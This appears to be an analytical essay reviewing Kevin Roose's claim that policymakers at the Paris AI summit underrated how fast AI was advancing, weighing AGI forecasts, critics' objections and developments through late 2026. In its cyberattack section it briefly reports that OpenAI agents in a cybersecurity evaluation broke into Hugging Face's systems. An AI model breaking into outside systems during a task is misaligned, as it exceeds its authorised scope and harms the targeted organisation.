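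## The claim that policymakers underrated the speed of AI

The White House arranged to test models before release only after Anthropic had built one that could expose weaknesses in the systems of banks and hospitals. Roose had worried about this kind of delay in the last of his five notes. His argument there has four steps:

1. The heads of the leading AI companies expect AGI soon. Hassabis said it could arrive within five years, and Amodei and Altman had predicted it even sooner, possibly within a year or two.
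2. Even if you discount these forecasts because company heads made them, they call for urgent preparation.
3. The discussions Roose heard in Paris lacked that urgency.
4. Policymakers therefore do not grasp how soon powerful AI could arrive, or how disruptive it could be.

Roose compared the scene to "policymakers on horseback, struggling to install seatbelts on a passing Lamborghini". He had been listening to people discuss how to govern AI systems that were already several years old, with rules he expected to be outdated soon after they were written.

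The image doesn't quite fit Roose's claim. A rider can see that a car is fast and still be unable to catch it, so the comparison describes slow institutions, whereas Roose said he was surprised that officials had not noticed the speed. He did make some allowance for this, writing that he didn't mean to "pile on", that many policymakers were doing their best to keep pace, and that he wasn't sure what to do about the problem.

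### The forecasts

The company heads' forecasts were less alike than they look in the dispatch. At Davos a year later, Zanny Minton Beddoes, who had interviewed Hassabis and Amodei together in Paris, reminded them of their predictions. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026), Hassabis had given a 50% chance of a system with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. Amodei's statement on the summit, which Anthropic published, forecasts AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" "possibly by 2026 or 2027" and "almost certainly no later than 2030". That is more specific than AGI, a term he dislikes.

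All of them had an interest in short timelines. Max Read, a journalist and critic of the technology industry, argued in the Columbia Journalism Review interview *Q&A* (2025) that talk of imminent AGI helps AI companies raise money. OpenAI had another reason to like the term, because its contract with Microsoft let it leave the partnership once its board declared AGI. Read thought the term had no agreed meaning, and that reporters who used it as the companies did became "part of the industry". In his newsletter, he added that insiders had been whispering such predictions for years and no longer had much credibility on timing.

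The AI Now Institute made a similar case and cited Roose's work as an example of the belief it was criticising. It called AGI a myth that sustains investment and gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI already does. It also pointed to a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

These are good reasons to discount the forecasts, but they don't show that the forecasts were wrong. The survey was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could doubt that scaling would be enough and still expect AGI soon by another route. Read also wrote in March 2025 that evidence was growing that progress in capability was slowing. Developments over the next eighteen months counted heavily against that claim, though his complaint about the word has held up much better.

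Roose made his case more fully in a column of 14 March 2025, "Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready", which also ran in the Oman Observer as *AI will soon be smarter than humans*. He granted that AI executives profit from hype, but said that people without their incentives, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were saying similar things. He also found it unusual that the people closest to the technology were the most worried about it. He recalled that when he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside the social media companies was warning that their apps could cause chaos.

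He also cited the models' performance. GPT-4o, a standard OpenAI model, had scored 9% on a hard mathematics competition, and o1, a reasoning model the company released months later, scored 74%. Software engineers told him that AI now did most of their coding. This was a much better argument than the one in the dispatch, which relied almost entirely on what three chief executives expected.

### Whether a discounted forecast still calls for haste

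How much a discount weakens the case for urgency depends on how much harm being late would do. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule needs three years to take effect, so a government starting today is too late if AGI arrives within three years. A sceptic puts the chance of that at 5% and a believer at 30%. If the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year, waiting a year raises the sceptic's risk of being late from 5% to about 6.6%, and the believer's from 30% to about 38%. The believer should start now if being late would do more than about 13 times as much harm as hurrying, and the sceptic should if it would do more than about 60 times as much.

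Both of them should therefore hurry to prevent a catastrophe, but only the believer should hurry to prevent a moderate harm. Roose was right that a discount doesn't settle the matter, but he needed to say how bad he thought the harm would be. In the dispatch, he mostly asks questions about that.

Hurrying can also do harm, because lawmakers who don't yet understand a technology may write bad rules. Hassabis, who has one of the shorter timelines, told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026 that wrong regulation is worse than none, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from mid-2026, concedes that laws written in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless requirements and missed the real dangers.

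Roose replied in the March column that most preparation is worth doing anyway. He listed better cybersecurity, modern energy infrastructure, faster approval of AI-designed drugs and teaching people about AI, and said he would want to start now even if AGI came in 2036. This argument is strong for most of his list, since better cybersecurity, for example, is useful whatever happens, but it is weaker for the regulations he also listed to prevent the most serious harms, which are the item people argue about.

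Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a more basic objection. They think AI will change society slowly even if it improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the long process in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. For example, a language model is an invention and an AI code editor is a product, and there is a big gap between the two. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they conclude that the effects will unfold over decades and that existing institutions are enough to keep humans in control. On this view, a policymaker in Paris could accept all the dates Roose gave without considering the situation an emergency.

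One reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that a slow transformation can still be different in kind from those caused by earlier technologies. A more practical problem is that the theory fits some of Roose's worries better than others. An employer has to reorganise a business before AI can replace its staff, but a hacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

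### What officials believed

Amodei shared Roose's impression of the summit. In his statement, he called it a "missed opportunity" and asked governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans and help measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Amodei was blunter on Roose's own podcast on 28 February, in Hard Fork's *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame* (2025). According to the blogger Manton Reece's transcript of his remarks on the summit, Amodei said that people would look back in 2026 and 2027, and warned public officials and company leaders not to "look like a fool in retrospect". He thought some people at the conference would look foolish. His account supports Roose's description of the mood in Paris, but it is hardly independent, since Amodei had supplied one of the forecasts that people were supposedly ignoring.

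At least one senior official had taken those forecasts seriously. Ben Buchanan was President Biden's top adviser on AI until three weeks before the summit. In The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025), a Times podcast from 4 March, he said he expected "extraordinarily capable AI systems" within a couple of years, quite likely during Trump's term. He based this on trends he had seen while working in the White House, and said the AI companies had kept telling officials that this was coming much sooner than they thought.

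Klein then asked what the administration had planned for workers. Buchanan said officials had talked to economists, but anything substantial would have needed Congress, so the work was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise". Klein complained that people would tell him the most transformative technology in history was two or three years away, then give vague answers when he asked what to do about it.

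Buchanan understood how fast AI was advancing and still had no plan for jobs. This weakens Roose's conclusion, because a lack of plans doesn't by itself show that officials were unaware of the speed. Some people in Paris may have heard the forecasts and disbelieved them, as Bouverot seems to have done with the more extreme risks. Others may have believed them and wanted to reach AGI first. Roose could have told these groups apart by asking officials when they expected AGI, but he doesn't report any answers.

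Disagreement became easier to see later. In one video report from CBS News' 2026 collection *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, Trump brushed off warnings about AI even though technology executives were themselves saying that it was advancing too fast.

### Roose's questions in December 2026

Roose asked what policymakers would do if AI could replace millions of white-collar workers, improve itself, carry out cyberattacks on its own, or speed up science. These four possibilities have developed at very different speeds.

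The evidence is weakest on jobs. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that AI might eliminate half of all junior office jobs within one to five years. Hassabis expected new jobs to make up for the losses in the near term. Minton Beddoes told them that economists could see no clear effect of AI in the employment data, and blamed rising unemployment on overhiring after the pandemic. The next month, an opinion column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a sharp drop in hiring of entry-level coders. In the middle of the year, Amodei still called lasting job losses "a decent possibility" and proposed wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs. AI has not put millions of office workers out of work, so the evidence on this question still favors Narayanan and Kapoor.

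Companies now rely heavily on AI to build AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own models. Amodei said at Davos that some of his engineers no longer wrote code, and that models might do most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. But he also said that AI can't speed up every part of the process, because companies still have to make chips and wait for training runs to finish. Hassabis doubted that AI could develop better AI entirely without people. So what Roose called "recursive self-improvement" has started in the sense that AI helps write its successors, but people still direct the work.

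Cyberattacks have come closest to what Roose feared. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, whose chief executive he had quoted in Paris, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by METR (August 2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. CyberScoop (November 2026) reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had also seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The agency added that these attacks were faster and cheaper but not new in kind, and that good security practice would stop nearly all of them. Roose had said that good security practice was one of the preparations worth making anyway.

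Progress in science has been uneven, but mathematics moved very quickly. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, on 4 December.

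Drug discovery, the example Roose gave, is much further behind. Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that Hassabis also runs, raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, but in October 澎湃新闻 reported that it was still planning its first human trial. Hassabis had said at Davos that the difference arises because a computer can check a proof, while a chemist may have to test a compound in a laboratory. Regulators then typically take seven or eight years to approve a drug, according to Amodei. Roose had asked how institutions should prepare for faster drug discovery, and Amodei's essay suggests that agencies decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept.

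### The dates

AI advanced about as fast as Roose's sources said it would, but that does not mean AGI arrived when they expected.

Hassabis's forecast has held up best so far, partly because it allowed the most time. "Within five years" of the summit runs to February 2030. In January 2026 he said he was on the same timeline, and by October he expected AGI in two to three years, as reported by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. That would be late 2028 or 2029, within his original window. In November 2026, Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg uses that term for AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can, which is a lower standard than Hassabis's.

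Amodei's forecast is harder to score because its date keeps moving. In February 2025 he told Roose that AI systems much smarter than humans at almost everything were a year or two away. In mid-2026 he wrote that his "country of geniuses" was likely if current trends continued for "only a year or two longer". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin as long as the forecast itself. But in his statement on the summit he called 2026 or 2027 only possible and was nearly certain only about 2030, so it is too early to call him wrong.

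In his March column, Roose made a different and safer prediction that one or more companies would claim AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that people would dispute whether it counted. OpenAI came very close to making that claim on 3 September 2026, when it launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, its president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", but he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and did not formally declare that OpenAI had built it. Siegler's (2026) *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Three days later, 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that an OpenAI executive considered AGI only 80% complete, with an internal system due by the end of the year.

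Roose had written that such debates "mostly won't matter", because very powerful AI would be here whatever people called it. That is a fair point for someone worried about hacking, but it is less helpful for judging the dispatch. The best models of late 2026 arguably meet the dispatch's definition, which requires only human-level ability in "many domains", but they do not meet Hassabis's standard of every human cognitive ability.

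### Whether policymakers misjudged it

The best evidence that policymakers underrated the speed of AI is what governments later changed. The Trump administration dropped one testing programme in January 2025. By June 2026 it was building another because of a capability Roose had named in his questions. Amodei wrote in mid-2026 that many policymakers had become more open to acting, but that their first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

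In the same essay, he was also kinder to policymakers than he had been on Hard Fork. He wrote that AI had looked much more mundane to people who judged it by what it could do at the time. Its most radical effects hadn't appeared yet, which made it hard to design good policies even for someone who wanted to. An official who wasn't alarmed at the Paris summit was therefore not necessarily missing something obvious, though Amodei and Roose had both told officials where to look.

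Slow institutions remain a problem even where officials have understood how fast AI is moving. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that when Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September 2026, the American review of new models was voluntary and Europe had no check before release.
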